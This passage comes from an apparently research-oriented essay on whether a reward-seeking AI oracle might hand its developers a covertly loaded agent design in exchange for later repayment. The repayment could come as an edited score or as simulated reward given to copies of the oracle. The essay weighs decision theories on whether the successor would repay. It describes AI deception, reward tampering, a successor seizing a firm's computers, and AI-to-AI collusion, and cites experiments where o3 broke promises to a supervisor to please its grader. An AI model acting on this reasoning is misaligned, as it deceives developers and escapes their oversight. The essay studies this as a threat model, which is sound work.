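One way to repay the oracle is to make its answer come true. If the oracle forecast a share price, the successor moves the price, as in Armstrong's chain of oracles. If the oracle's score depends on how much money the successor saves, the successor only has to save a lot, or make the accounts show that it did. The firm would see a purchasing agent that worked well. An oracle that cares only about its episode would want this whatever it has learned to value, because the firm's own procedure would raise the score. But the score can't go above the usual maximum, and some answers would take great power to fulfil. Moving a stock market is harder than changing a number in a database.

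The successor could also change the oracle's recorded score directly. This requires little more than access to the scoring computer, so b could be higher, and the successor may be able to enter a score far above the usual maximum. Whether the oracle would want this depends on what training has made it care about. It may have learned to want a high recorded score, or to want its answers to meet the criteria behind the score. Both kinds of oracle would have given the same answers in training, as long as nobody tampered with the scores. An oracle that wants a high score would welcome the change, but one that wants to meet the criteria would have no use for it, because its answers would be no better.

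Suppose the firm scores the design in July as planned, but the successor does not gain power until two years later. The successor could still go back and edit the score. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs might behave well in training in order to gain power later, defines a beyond-episode goal as one whose horizon extends past the period that training actively pressures a model to optimize over. The length of an episode therefore depends on how developers train the model.

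If the developers make every score final within a day, training gives an oracle no reason to care about an edit two years later. But they may have good reason to revise old scores. They could score an answer at once with their best guess and correct the score as they learn how the answer worked out, which would help an AI learn to plan far ahead. An oracle trained this way would learn to care about the final corrected score, and its successor's edit might count as one more correction.

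The same issue arises with punishment. Redwood Research observes in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that AIs that seek reward are often too short-sighted to care whether they will eventually be caught, at least until developers retroactively train them to care. Developers who do this to deter misbehavior could also be teaching an oracle to care about delayed repayment.

Caring about only one episode is therefore different from caring about only the near future. An oracle could be indifferent to every other question it will answer and still care what happens in ten years to its score for this one. *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability*, a post about AIs that covertly serve an outside party, seems to treat the two as the same. It lists caring about reward beyond the current episode as a condition for a future or retroactive payment to have any effect. That is true of a payment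 for some other episode, but not of a late correction to the score for this one.

### Simulated reward

With simulated reward, the timing hardly matters, because the successor starts a new episode and gives the reward within it. It can run its copies of the oracle's session in July or in fifty years and give a high reward to each copy that hands over the loaded design. It needs the oracle's program and a record of the question, but not access to the original score.

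An oracle that cares only about its own episode would also want this reward, as long as it thinks its episode might be one of the copies. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* credits Carlsmith with a version of this idea and calls it speculative. In that version, a short-sighted AI believes that a future AI has taken over and is simulating it to give it an incentive to work towards the takeover.

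The original oracle and its copies are in different positions. Giving the loaded design costs the original h − l, and it gains nothing from what happens to the copies. A copy earns its reward by giving the design, and it earns it in the plain causal sense, since the successor looks at the copy's answer and then pays. An oracle that can't tell which it is has to weigh the two cases. Let s be the chance it assigns to being one of the successor's copies, and k the reward a copy gets for an honest answer. If the successor pays in no other way, the oracle should give the loaded design when

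s(R − k) > (1 − s)(h − l).

With the earlier figures, if the successor gives honest copies their usual 0.8, s has to exceed about 0.05 for the well-hidden design and 0.5 for the costly one. If the successor gives honest copies nothing, these thresholds fall to about 0.01 and 0.17.

How large s should be depends on a disputed question about how to count copies. Suppose the oracle expects to give the loaded design, and thinks there is a 6 per cent chance that the successor will someday run 1,000 copies of it. Under the self-sampling assumption, the oracle is almost certainly a copy if the successor runs them, and is the original if the successor runs none, so s is about 0.06. This is enough for the well-hidden design but not for the costly one. Under the self-indication assumption, the oracle compares the expected number of copies with the number of originals. It expects 60 copies for one original,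 so s is about 0.98 and both designs are worth giving. The number of copies therefore hardly matters to an oracle that accepts the first assumption, but if the oracle accepts the second, the successor can make up for almost any doubt about its honesty by running more copies.

The reasoning is also circular, because the oracle's best answer can depend on which answer it expects to give. If it is sure that it will answer honestly, it expects nobody to build this successor and has no reason to think that it is one of the successor's copies. Leaving aside copies that some other AI might run, s is then zero and honesty is the better choice. If the oracle instead expects to give the loaded design, it may have reason to give it.

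*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper about using AI systems purely to make predictions, describes a similar danger called anthropic capture. In one version, a future hostile superintelligence runs many simulations of a predictive system to influence what it predicts. If the system takes seriously the possibility that it is in one of these simulations, it may predict that the world is about to change in whatever way the superintelligence chooses, which lets the superintelligence get almost any prediction out of it. This doesn't depend on reward, so a system that has never sought reward could still be vulnerable. One hope the paper mentions is that a model would consider the simulation hypothesis but dismiss it.

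The paper also warns that a lucky result from a random number generator may make a model suspect it is in a simulation, where such luck would be convenient. Counterfactual oracles depend on this kind of luck. If people build a successor after reading a lone counterfactual oracle's answer, the successor comes too late to affect the oracle's real reward, but it can run copies of the episode in which an erasure always happens.

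Suppose the real chance of an erasure is 1 per cent and s is 0.06. The oracle then has about a 0.9 per cent chance of facing a real erasure and a 6 per cent chance of facing a simulated one. Roughly 86 per cent of the cases in which it could earn anything are therefore simulations, and making real erasures rarer would raise that share. Simulated reward makes the deal possible again for the design that looked safest against it, but only if the oracle takes seriously the possibility that it is a copy.

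*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that an AI that believes it is in a simulation has an incentive to serve what it takes to be the simulators' goals, because they might turn it off. But an AI with insatiable goals may have a reason to ignore them. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it might have a whole planet to gain in a real world, so it may decide to act as if its world is real even if the chance of that is small. An oracle whose top score is 1 can't reason this way, because it has no more to gain in reality than in a simulation. A low ceiling on reward therefore makes simulated reward harder to dismiss, although it also makes a direct payment less attractive.

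The paper adds that an AI's belief in simulators could fade over time if they never appear to intervene. An oracle that answers one question and shuts down doesn't run long enough for that to happen.

### Distant incentives and rival payers

Parties other than the successor might also reward an oracle after the fact. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research discussed the general question in a February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, and returned to it in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. The latter argues that whoever ends up in power will probably spend at least some resources on rewarding past AIs for behavior it wanted, because doing so takes very few. It could reward the past actions themselves or use simulations.

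An AI that responds to such incentives only needs a view about who is likely to be in charge later, not contact with whoever would reward it. If it expects its developers to be in charge, the incentive favors them; otherwise, it might help somebody else displace them. Redwood Research calls this plausible but quite uncertain. Designing a powerful agent is surely very high-stakes work, and Redwood expects the effect to be most noticeable in such work because many parties would want to sway the AI's decisions.

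*secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* lists fairly demanding requirements for such an AI. It must work out that an outside party could control its reward, and what that party's interests are. It must also weigh the distant reward against its immediate one, and act without the developer noticing. An oracle that designs the agent that would reward it can skip some of this, because the outside party is the agent it is describing, and that agent needs the design from it. According to the post, such influence is more feasible where distant incentives don't conflict with local ones, which in the break-even condition means that h − l is close to zero.

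Several parties might want different designs from the same oracle. The firm wants a plain one, a competitor might want one with a back door for its own use, and an AI that is already at large might want one that will take its side. If the oracle's reward has a ceiling, all of them can offer the top score and none can win by offering more. The oracle will then compare how likely each is to be in a position to give the reward, and how likely it would then be to do so. The firm has an advantage because it is already in charge, but so does the oracle's own successor, because the oracle's answer helps to put it in power.

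The firm can use that advantage by making its own offer. Suppose it promises to raise the reward for an honest answer to 1 once it has confirmed that the design is what it appears to be, and the oracle thinks there is a chance d that the firm will keep this promise. On the invented figures, an honest answer is now worth d + 0.8(1 − d). If d is 0.2, this comes to 0.84, and the chance of repayment, r, that the oracle needs for the well-hidden design rises from 0.08 to about 0.40. If d is 0.5, an honest answer is worth 0.9 and r must be above about 0.87. Once d passes 0.58, the oracle should turn down even a successor that is certain to repay. A promise that the oracle gives an even chance of being kept is therefore a strong counter-offer, at least when the successor has only a 60 per cent chance of gaining power.

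Developers can run competing simulations too. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* suggests that an AI's belief that it is in a simulation could help people keep control of it. In training and testing, developers already put an AI through many episodes that they score themselves. An oracle that is unsure whether its current episode is real has to consider that it may be one of these, which leaves less probability that it is one of a successor's copies.

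### Whether trained systems care about reward

None of these offers would interest an AI that doesn't care about reward, and training by reward doesn't necessarily produce one that does. It may only leave the AI with habits that earned reward during training, such as checking code before submitting it, without the AI ever considering how people score it. The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The study changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, and observed whether their behavior changed too.

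They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of synthetic documents, written to look like news articles, memos or academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The grader and the leadership had to differ because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that its developers like the same thing. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by using it.

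The models were snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken during training and given no safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap between the two rates therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training by reward went on.

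Højmark and colleagues also tried trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They made 36 retrained versions of each of four snapshots and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later snapshots favored the grader's preference more strongly, but results changed little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others. Models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests also became more responsive to the grader. On one coding preference, the average shift in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

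Højmark and colleagues picked out one example that involved no retraining on documents. A user asked a late snapshot of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

These results are good evidence that beliefs about reward can drive a trained model's behavior, and that more training by reward can strengthen the effect. But the grader in the experiments would score the model's present work. No model had to give up any of that score for a later benefit from an agent that did not yet exist, so we can't infer from the study whether an oracle would take the prospect of such a benefit seriously.

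The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. An oracle that values reward for its own sake will accept it from anyone who can supply it within the episode. An oracle that seeks reward only so that people won't modify it has no use for a high score once its successor has taken control away from those people. The successor would have to offer that oracle something else, such as help with the goal it was protecting.

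## The view that the agent would repay

The break-even condition takes the successor's chance of repaying, r, as given. Some decision theorists offer a reason to expect r to be high. They hold that even a completely selfish traveller ought to pay the driver once in town. They were writing about Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem, but their reasoning applies to a successor with little change.

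By July, the purchasing agent has controlled the firm's computers for two months and has found the record of the session in which the oracle designed it. It can see that the oracle could have given a plain design, and gave this one because it expected repayment. The oracle can't help the agent any further or harm it. Suppose also that the agent would have to give something up to repay the oracle, and that it has no built-in rule about debts. An agent that would lose nothing by repaying, or that was designed to repay, doesn't need an argument for doing so.

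### The functional argument

A functional agent considers where else its decision procedure has been run. It is running that procedure now, on the input "I have power, and the oracle designed me hoping for repayment". The oracle ran something close to it in January, when it worked out what an agent of this design would do in July. If the procedure outputs "repay" on this input, the oracle probably foresaw repayment and provided this design, the firm built it, and the agent has its power, less what it gives up to repay. If the procedure outputs "keep everything", the oracle probably foresaw that and gave the firm some other design, so this agent never ran. The agent would rather have power and repay the oracle than never run, so it repays.

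Yudkowsky and Soares defend suppositions that seem absurd because they contradict what an agent knows, such as supposing that it never ran when it knows that it is running. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. One box holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Their functional agent, Fiona, can see the million. To evaluate taking both boxes, she supposes that her procedure outputs "take both" when it sees a full box. Under that supposition, the predictor has probably foreseen this and she is probably looking at an empty box. If she would take both boxes on finding the large one empty, a policy of leaving the $1,000 when both are full is worth $990,010 on average and a policy of taking it is worth $11,000, so she leaves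 it.

Fiona doesn't think her choice causes anything in the past. She uses suppositions to choose, but she doesn't believe the ones that contradict what she sees. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these suppositions to notes on scratch paper.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the transparent Newcomb problem is exactly equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker, and they ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect that the framing explains the difference, because the box story makes readers picture money left on a table, while the hitchhiker story makes them picture a man betraying the person who saved him from dying in the desert. The case of a successor that owes an oracle an edit to its score is probably closer to the box story. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay mainly because it is the decent thing to do should therefore be slow to conclude that the successor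 would repay the oracle.

The transparent boxes come from Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* defends choosing in this way. Drescher gave a simpler example in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. If physics is deterministic, we can define a property that a state of the universe has if the laws of physics lead from it to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. If Drescher wants the universe of a billion years ago to have had this property, he only has to raise his hand. He has as much choice about the property as about his hand, even though raising it doesn't change or cause anything in the past. The successor's decision in July is related in a similar way to a good forecast in January. Drescher concludes that it can make sense to act for the sake of something one already has. He says that his case rests on intuition, and that a convincing one would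 need a theory of what "would be the case if" means, which he didn't present.

A functional agent doesn't treat every correlation like this. In another old puzzle, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Fiona smokes, because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of what she will decide. Similarly, suppose the oracle expected repayment only because the design came from a family of designs whose members usually repay. Its forecast would then have been the same whatever this agent's reasoning led to, so the argument gives the agent no reason to pay. If the agent can read the record of the oracle's session, it might be able to find out whether the oracle made its forecast this way.

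### The updateless argument

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, reached the same conclusion by thinking about programs. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. It receives an input, X, which contains all the AI's memories and sense data, and must return an output. The world is a larger program that calls S as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. Choosing an output for X therefore fixes what every one of those calls returns, as well as the result of any other subroutine logically equivalent to S. The AI considers the programs that might be its world, finds the calls to S, and returns the output that makes those programs run in the way it most prefers. It doesn't discard a program merely because its observations show that it isn't in that one.

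A short program describes the successor's situation. In January, the oracle evaluates S on the input "I have power, and the oracle designed me". If the result is "repay", the firm builds this agent; otherwise, it builds something else. In July, if the agent exists, the program calls S again on the same input and carries out the result. Both calls return the same output, and the January call determines whether the July call happens.

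Dai later changed the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories of the world, E. M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to a history if it follows f, and U(E) is how good that history is. The agent finds the best policy before it receives any input and afterwards only looks up what that policy prescribes.

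Choosing a policy rather than an act matters if, for example, the firm runs two copies of the successor and the oracle needs only one of them to repay it. If each copy chooses its act separately, both might repay, or each might leave it to the other. A policy can specify that only the copy with the lower serial number repays.

One of the opening examples in *UDT1.01*, the first in a series of posts on updateless decision theory, is a person who will help someone else gain power only if the recipient will very likely use some of it to leave the helper better off. The oracle's offer to its successor has the same structure. The post also acknowledges that the theory is far from a working program. An agent with two possible acts and two possible observations at each of ten steps has 2^1023 policies to compare, a number with more than 300 digits. No real successor could search them all, but it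 wouldn't need to just to decide whether to repay one debt.

A comment under Dai's post proposed a simpler rule, "do what my creator would want me to do". The AI imagines its creator filling in a table with the best output for every input, and looks up the entry for the input it received. The rule handles counterfactual mugging, since the creator would have wanted an AI that pays. Whether the rule tells the successor to repay depends on who counts as its creator. The oracle would have filled in "repay me", but the firm, which paid for the computers and thought it was getting a purchasing agent, would have wanted something else.

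### How good the forecast has to be

Let V be what the successor gains if people build it, c the cost of repaying, and a the chance that the oracle's forecast is right, whichever way the successor would decide. For simplicity, suppose that people build whatever design the oracle gives, and that the oracle gives this one only if it expects repayment. A successor with a policy of paying comes into existence with probability a and is then left with V − c. A successor with a policy of refusing comes into existence only if the oracle makes a mistake, with probability 1 − a, and keeps all of V. Paying is the better policy when

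a(V − c) > (1 − a)V.

Dividing by aV and rearranging gives

c/V < 2 − 1/a.

| Accuracy of the forecast, a | Largest share of V worth paying |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.51 | about 4% |
| 0.60 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 67% |
| 0.90 | 89% |
| 0.99 | 99% |

If a is 0.6, the right-hand side is 2 − 1.667, or one third. If power is worth 100 to the successor and repaying takes 20 of that, a policy of repaying is worth 0.6 × 80, or 48, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.4 × 100, or 40. If a is 0.51, the oracle is barely better than a coin toss, but the successor should still repay up to about 4 per cent of what it gained.

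An oracle needs far less than four per cent of a great deal of power. The traveller's fare was a thousandth of the value of his life, and the successor's repayment could be a much smaller fraction than that, because an agent that controls the whole firm loses almost nothing by changing one number in a database. If c is a millionth of V, the forecast only has to be right 50.000025 per cent of the time. Soares and Fallenstein also stress that such problems don't require a perfect predictor. In their prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose opponent makes the same move 90 per cent of the time averages 1.8 points by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting.

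The word "accuracy" can mislead here. Suppose nine agents in ten would repay and the oracle simply expects every agent to repay. It is right 90 per cent of the time, but it would have given the design to a refuser just as readily, so no agent gains anything by being a payer. What matters is how much more likely people are to build the agent if it would pay. If p is the chance that they build a payer and q the chance that they build a refuser, the condition becomes

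c/V < 1 − q/p.

The share of V that the successor should be willing to pay depends only on the ratio of p to q. If the oracle is choosing among a million designs, and willingness to pay raises this one's chances from one in a million to two in a million, the successor should pay up to half of V. The firm's hesitation doesn't change this limit as long as the firm is equally likely to reject agents that would pay and agents that wouldn't, because it then lowers p and q by the same factor.

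This form of the condition also shows that the less an oracle has to lose by giving a design, the less reason its successor has to repay. In the earlier example, an oracle with a well-hidden design had so little to lose that it would give the design even if it thought the successor nine times as likely to refuse as to repay. A successor that would probably refuse gets its power anyway, so q is close to p and the reason to pay shrinks. Competition between designs restores that reason. If the oracle can compare many loaded designs, it will pick the one most likely to repay, so an agent that would refuse will be passed over for one that would repay.

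V also needs care, because it is the difference between what happens if people build this agent and what happens if they don't. An agent that wants power for itself gets nothing if the firm builds something else. But an agent that only wants the firm to save money on supplies would get that under the plain design too, so its V is close to zero and it has almost nothing to repay the oracle for. The argument works best for successors whose goals nobody else would have served.

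### Why reason this way at all

Causal decision theorists can accept the policy calculation, which shows that payers do better on average than refusers. But they dispute whether that result gives an agent that already has its power any reason to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer several arguments for this view. In one, they note that causal and evidential agents would bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if they were warned about the transparent boxes in advance. They argue that if binding oneself to an act is rational, then predictably acting as if one had is rational too. This argument fits the successor's case well because the successor never had a chance to bind itself.

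Another argument for repaying is that some decision theories give agents a reason to avoid information. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold, because it knows that it will take both boxes if it sees that one is full. Similarly, a successor that refuses to repay only because it can see that it already exists would have done better with no way of checking. Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, never has a reason to avoid learning something. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a theory of rational choice should ever give an agent such a reason.

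Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the argument that agents who follow functional decision theory get more of what they want. They ask the reader to imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter in case she adopts the correct theory and does worse in life. Critics such as Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, reply that irrational agents end up richer in some problems. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can be rigged, for instance if a mind reader rewards people for following a particular theory, but they deny that it is rigged when the predictor responds only to what the agent will do. By this standard the oracle's deal is not rigged, because the oracle responds only to whether the successor will repay it, not to the successor's reasons.

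A further argument is that agents that refuse to pay are unstable, which might suggest that any sufficiently advanced successor would end up as the paying kind, but it doesn't show that the successor would repay the oracle. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, observes that causal and evidential agents refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging but would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand. An agent like this has a reason to rewrite itself. *UDT1.01* infers that work on such a decision procedure is wasted, because a capable AI will replace it. However, a causal agent rewrites itself only for predictions still to come, so the successor might become an agent that repays everyone who helps it from then on and still give the oracle nothing.

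### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Yudkowsky and Soares count the philosopher David Gauthier among their forerunners. Gauthier wanted to show that a person who cares only about satisfying their own preferences still has reason to be moral. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues in *Morals by Agreement* that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards others who share it, because people with this disposition do best in their dealings with each other. He argues that it is then rational to act on the disposition too. Gauthier called such a person a constrained maximiser, someone who pursues their own interests except where this would break an agreement that benefits everyone in it.

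Seeming trustworthy and then cheating would be better still if it worked. According to Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Gauthier answered that people are too translucent for this, because they can't always hide their intentions while negotiating an agreement. A successor may be more translucent than any person, since the oracle wrote its design.

Parfit tested the view with two people on a desert island. The first has made himself disposed to ignore threats so that the second can't enslave him. In a careless moment, the second threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, acting on a disposition is rational if one had good reason to expect benefits from acquiring it, so the first man should refuse and die. Gauthier revised his view to require that one can still reasonably believe that acquiring the disposition made one's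 life go better. Parfit suggested a stricter version, in which having the disposition must be in one's interest at the time of acting.

The last two views disagree about whether the successor should repay. On Gauthier's revised view it should, because its trustworthiness got it built and it can still see that. On Parfit's stricter version it should not, because although trustworthiness served it in January, while the oracle was choosing, in July it would do better to lose that disposition for the few seconds it takes to decide. Parfit thought Gauthier had no good way to rule out this version, and David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, rejected any argument that carrying out an intention is rational because the intention is. Functional decision theory doesn't depend on that argument, because the agent evaluates the decision itself without having to ask whether a disposition was worth acquiring.

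Gauthier's agent also has two reasons not to repay that Fiona lacks. First, the successor never agreed to anything, because the oracle acted on a forecast and not on a promise. Second, a constrained maximiser keeps its agreements with other constrained maximisers, but this oracle seeks reward and would presumably break any agreement that got in the way.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, asks again what reasons a person has if they want their life to go as well as possible. MacIntosh, in a later article, describes the resulting theory as one on which it is rational to give and keep an assurance, but no longer rational to carry out a failed threat. Someone who keeps a worthwhile promise is still better off than if there had been no deal, while someone who carries out a failed threat usually ends up worse off than if they had never made the threat.

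Functional agents don't pay everyone either. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop the release of information that would cost Fiona $1,000,000, and makes the demand only if she expects Fiona to pay. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09 per cent of the time, a policy of refusing costs Fiona $900 on average, so she refuses even after receiving the demand. Paying would make blackmail more likely, unlike paying the driver, which makes rescue more likely. An oracle that wants payment from a successor of this kind therefore has to have helped it, because a threat would give the successor no reason to pay.

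### When the oracle's answer did not lead to the agent

In the cases so far, the agent exists because of the oracle's answer, but in Armstrong's chain of counterfactual oracles, the AI that takes power on Wednesday would have arisen anyway. If it repays the oracle, the benefit is that a misaligned AI gets started earlier in the world where people read the forecast. Wei Dai noted that it therefore faces counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that *Timeline of decision theory* traces to a March 2009 post by Vladimir Nesov.

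The kind of oracle doesn't determine which problem the agent faces. If an automated scorer builds and tests the agent after an erasure, then a counterfactual oracle's answer has led to the agent's creation, and the agent is in the hitchhiker's position.

Wednesday's AI faces better odds than the fair coin in counterfactual mugging. Let G be how much it values the earlier start in the world where people read the forecast, k the extra chance of that start if the oracle can count on repayment, and c what the AI gives up if it repays. At a 1 per cent chance of erasure, a policy of repaying gains 0.99kG on average and loses at most 0.01c, so it is worth having whenever c is below 99kG. Even if k is only 2 per cent, an updateless AI should be willing to give up nearly twice what the earlier start is worth to it, whereas the hitchhiker should never pay more than the ride is worth. Erasures are rare,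 which makes a counterfactual oracle useful to people and also makes this bargain attractive to an updateless AI, because it would hardly ever have to repay.

An agent can consistently pay in the hitchhiker's position and refuse here. Yudkowsky notes that an agent using timeless decision theory pays the driver even without the updateless feature. Its presence in town depends on its own decision procedure, so it treats that fact as open while it decides. A coin or an erasure device doesn't depend on its procedure in this way. If the agent accepts the erasure as settled, it would gain nothing by paying, so it keeps its money. *UDT1.01* distinguishes the two cases by calling the driver's response a "retrocausal" effect, on the agent's own past, and the mugger's a "cross-branch" effect, on a timeline the agent isn't in.

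Gauthier's later theory suggests another reason to separate them. A successor that repays the oracle that designed it is better off than it would have been with no deal, as long as c is less than V. Wednesday's AI would have existed anyway, so paying leaves it worse off.

The AI must also care about the other world. Dai's theory easily allows for this, because an agent in it has preferences about how a whole collection of possible programs run. But G is zero for an AI that values only what happens in the world it is in. G is also zero for an AI that cares about other worlds but expects the AI started there on Tuesday to have different goals. The counterfactual deal requires much more of the agent than the ordinary one, so evidence that an AI would repay its rescuer would be weak evidence that it would repay here.

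### A standpoint the successor never had

The policy calculation compares a(V − c) with (1 − a)V, two averages that include the possibility that the agent never runs. The obvious objection is that the successor is never in a position to take that gamble. In July it knows that it exists, and it is choosing between V − c and V. The traveller spent some time in the desert not knowing whether he would get a ride, but the successor never faced a similar uncertainty because it didn't exist before it first ran.

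*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of such payments as cooperation with one's past self rather than as a strange sort of decision theory. This may make the traveller's payment easier to accept, since by paying in town he cooperates with his earlier self in the desert. It doesn't do the same for the successor's payment, because the successor has no past self from before the forecast to cooperate with.

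The best reply is that the standpoint is a way of scoring policies, so nobody has to have occupied it. It is the right way to score them because of how the oracle chose. The oracle asked what an agent would do once it had power, knew it had power and could see that nothing more depended on the oracle, rather than what it would do while uncertain whether it would exist. A good forecaster in January therefore allowed for the agent thinking "But I already exist". If that thought would lead an agent to keep everything, the oracle would have reason to choose another design.

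If the oracle made its forecast by simulating the agent in detail, the simulated agent had the same thoughts in January, and its answer decided whether people would build the agent. The agent in July may be unable to tell whether it is the simulated one. It would have no such doubt if the oracle had only read the design and drawn conclusions from it.

The reply is less secure for an agent that has learned a great deal before its first decision. An updateless agent judges policies by its starting beliefs, which somebody has to specify. *UDT1.01* criticizes work on the theory for putting an enormous amount of information into these beliefs without explaining where it comes from. A successor trained on the firm's files might start out certain that the oracle chose it and the firm built it. If it treats that as fixed, it has no earlier point of view from which refusing to repay looks worse than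 repaying, so even a faithful updateless agent would keep everything. It would repay only if, according to its starting beliefs, its existence still depended on what it decides.

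## The view that the agent would not repay

A successor that follows causal decision theory keeps everything, whatever its starting beliefs. Like the causal traveller who has reached town, it prefers V to V − c. Causal theorists see no reason for it to repay just because the oracle favors agents that would.

Critics of causal decision theory often taunt its followers for ending up poor, since in Newcomb's problem people who take one box usually get the million and people who take both usually don't. David Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replied that causal theorists can't have lost the million by choosing badly, because it was already missing when they chose. Lewis wrote that the riches "were reserved for the irrational". He called this pre-rewarding irrationality, because the reward comes before the choice and the choice doesn't cause it.

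On this view, the oracle rewards an agent in advance for being willing to repay, and the reward is existence and power instead of the million dollars in Newcomb's problem. If a bad forecast leads the firm to build an agent that would refuse, that agent is simply lucky, and it would give away part of what it gained by repaying.

Later defenders of causal decision theory have asked which agents it is fair to compare. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the argument as a dialogue in which a two-boxer called Chloe complains that her opponent is comparing people who had different opportunities.

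Whether repaying does better depends on whether we compare all designs or only the agents people build. With the earlier figures, power is worth 100, the repayment is 20 and the forecast is right 60 per cent of the time. Of 100 designs that would repay, people build 60, which end up with 80 each, or 4,800 in total. Of 100 designs that would refuse, people build 40, which end up with 100 each, or 4,000 in total. Designs that would repay therefore do better on average, even though the refusers that get built end up with more each. A causal theorist will say that only the agents people built had anything to decide, so only they belong in the comparison.

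Lewis called the argument over Newcomb's problem a standoff, because evidential theorists can consistently deny that the predictor rewards irrationality. He proved that, except by surprise, no predictor could reward a choice in advance if evidential theory condemns it, because once a predictor convincingly announces a large reward for a choice, that choice becomes good news and evidential theory recommends it.

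His proof depends on a chooser who hasn't yet seen whether the money is there. The successor can see that it has power, so an evidential successor also refuses to repay, like the evidential traveller in town. The oracle can therefore reward in advance a choice that is irrational under both causal and evidential decision theory. Lewis's standoff doesn't arise, and the causal theorist's only opponents here are those who favor functional or updateless reasoning.

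### Guaranteed payoffs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill (2019) turns the causal theorist's complaint into a principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. The principle is that an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act would get it should choose the act that gets it the most. In July the successor is certain of both, so under this principle it should keep everything.

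In MacAskill's example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one holds a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box only if it expected the agent to take the right one. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. It left a note explaining that it expected the agent to take the right box. The agent is alone in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

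An agent that follows functional decision theory takes the left box and burns. If its procedure outputs "left", the simulation almost certainly did too, so the box is almost certainly empty and the agent saves $100. Even if the agent values its life at a trillion dollars, the expected loss from burning under a policy of going left is only a trillionth of a dollar. MacAskill thinks this recommendation is worse than any that causal or evidential decision theory makes.

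Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory, replied in the comments that going left is the best policy according to the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents are put into it, and that we should judge agents on everything this procedure might produce. MacAskill had objected that judging by earlier probabilities means ignoring evidence. On that approach, he argued, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then found they preferred hummus would have to order avocado. Demski answered that a policy can be to order hummus if you turn out to prefer it, and that this policy scores better even by the earlier probabilities.

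Bomb seems to me a poor guide to repayment if we consider only how horrible its outcome is, because the two cases differ in who bears the loss.

A functional agent that burns has gained nothing from its policy, because it is in the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor was wrong, whereas a successor that repays is usually in a case where the oracle was right, and has power because of its policy. Someone could therefore think that the agent should not burn but that the successor should repay. They could not base this view on Guaranteed Payoffs, which rules out both burning and repaying.

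Another commenter asked what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, an agent that does see one knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and even an updateless agent goes right. The same question matters for the oracle. Suppose it forecast what a successor that had not read the record of January's session would do. A successor that has read the record is deciding on an input the oracle never considered. Its decision on that input did not affect whether the firm built it, so even an updateless successor could keep everything.

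### Whether the oracle computed the same thing

The functional argument requires the oracle's forecast to depend on the successor's decision procedure. MacAskill points out that a predictor can do well without this dependence, for instance by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. A functional agent treats the link between nationality and choice as a mere correlation and takes both boxes, but MacAskill sees no sharp line between a correlation and a prediction.

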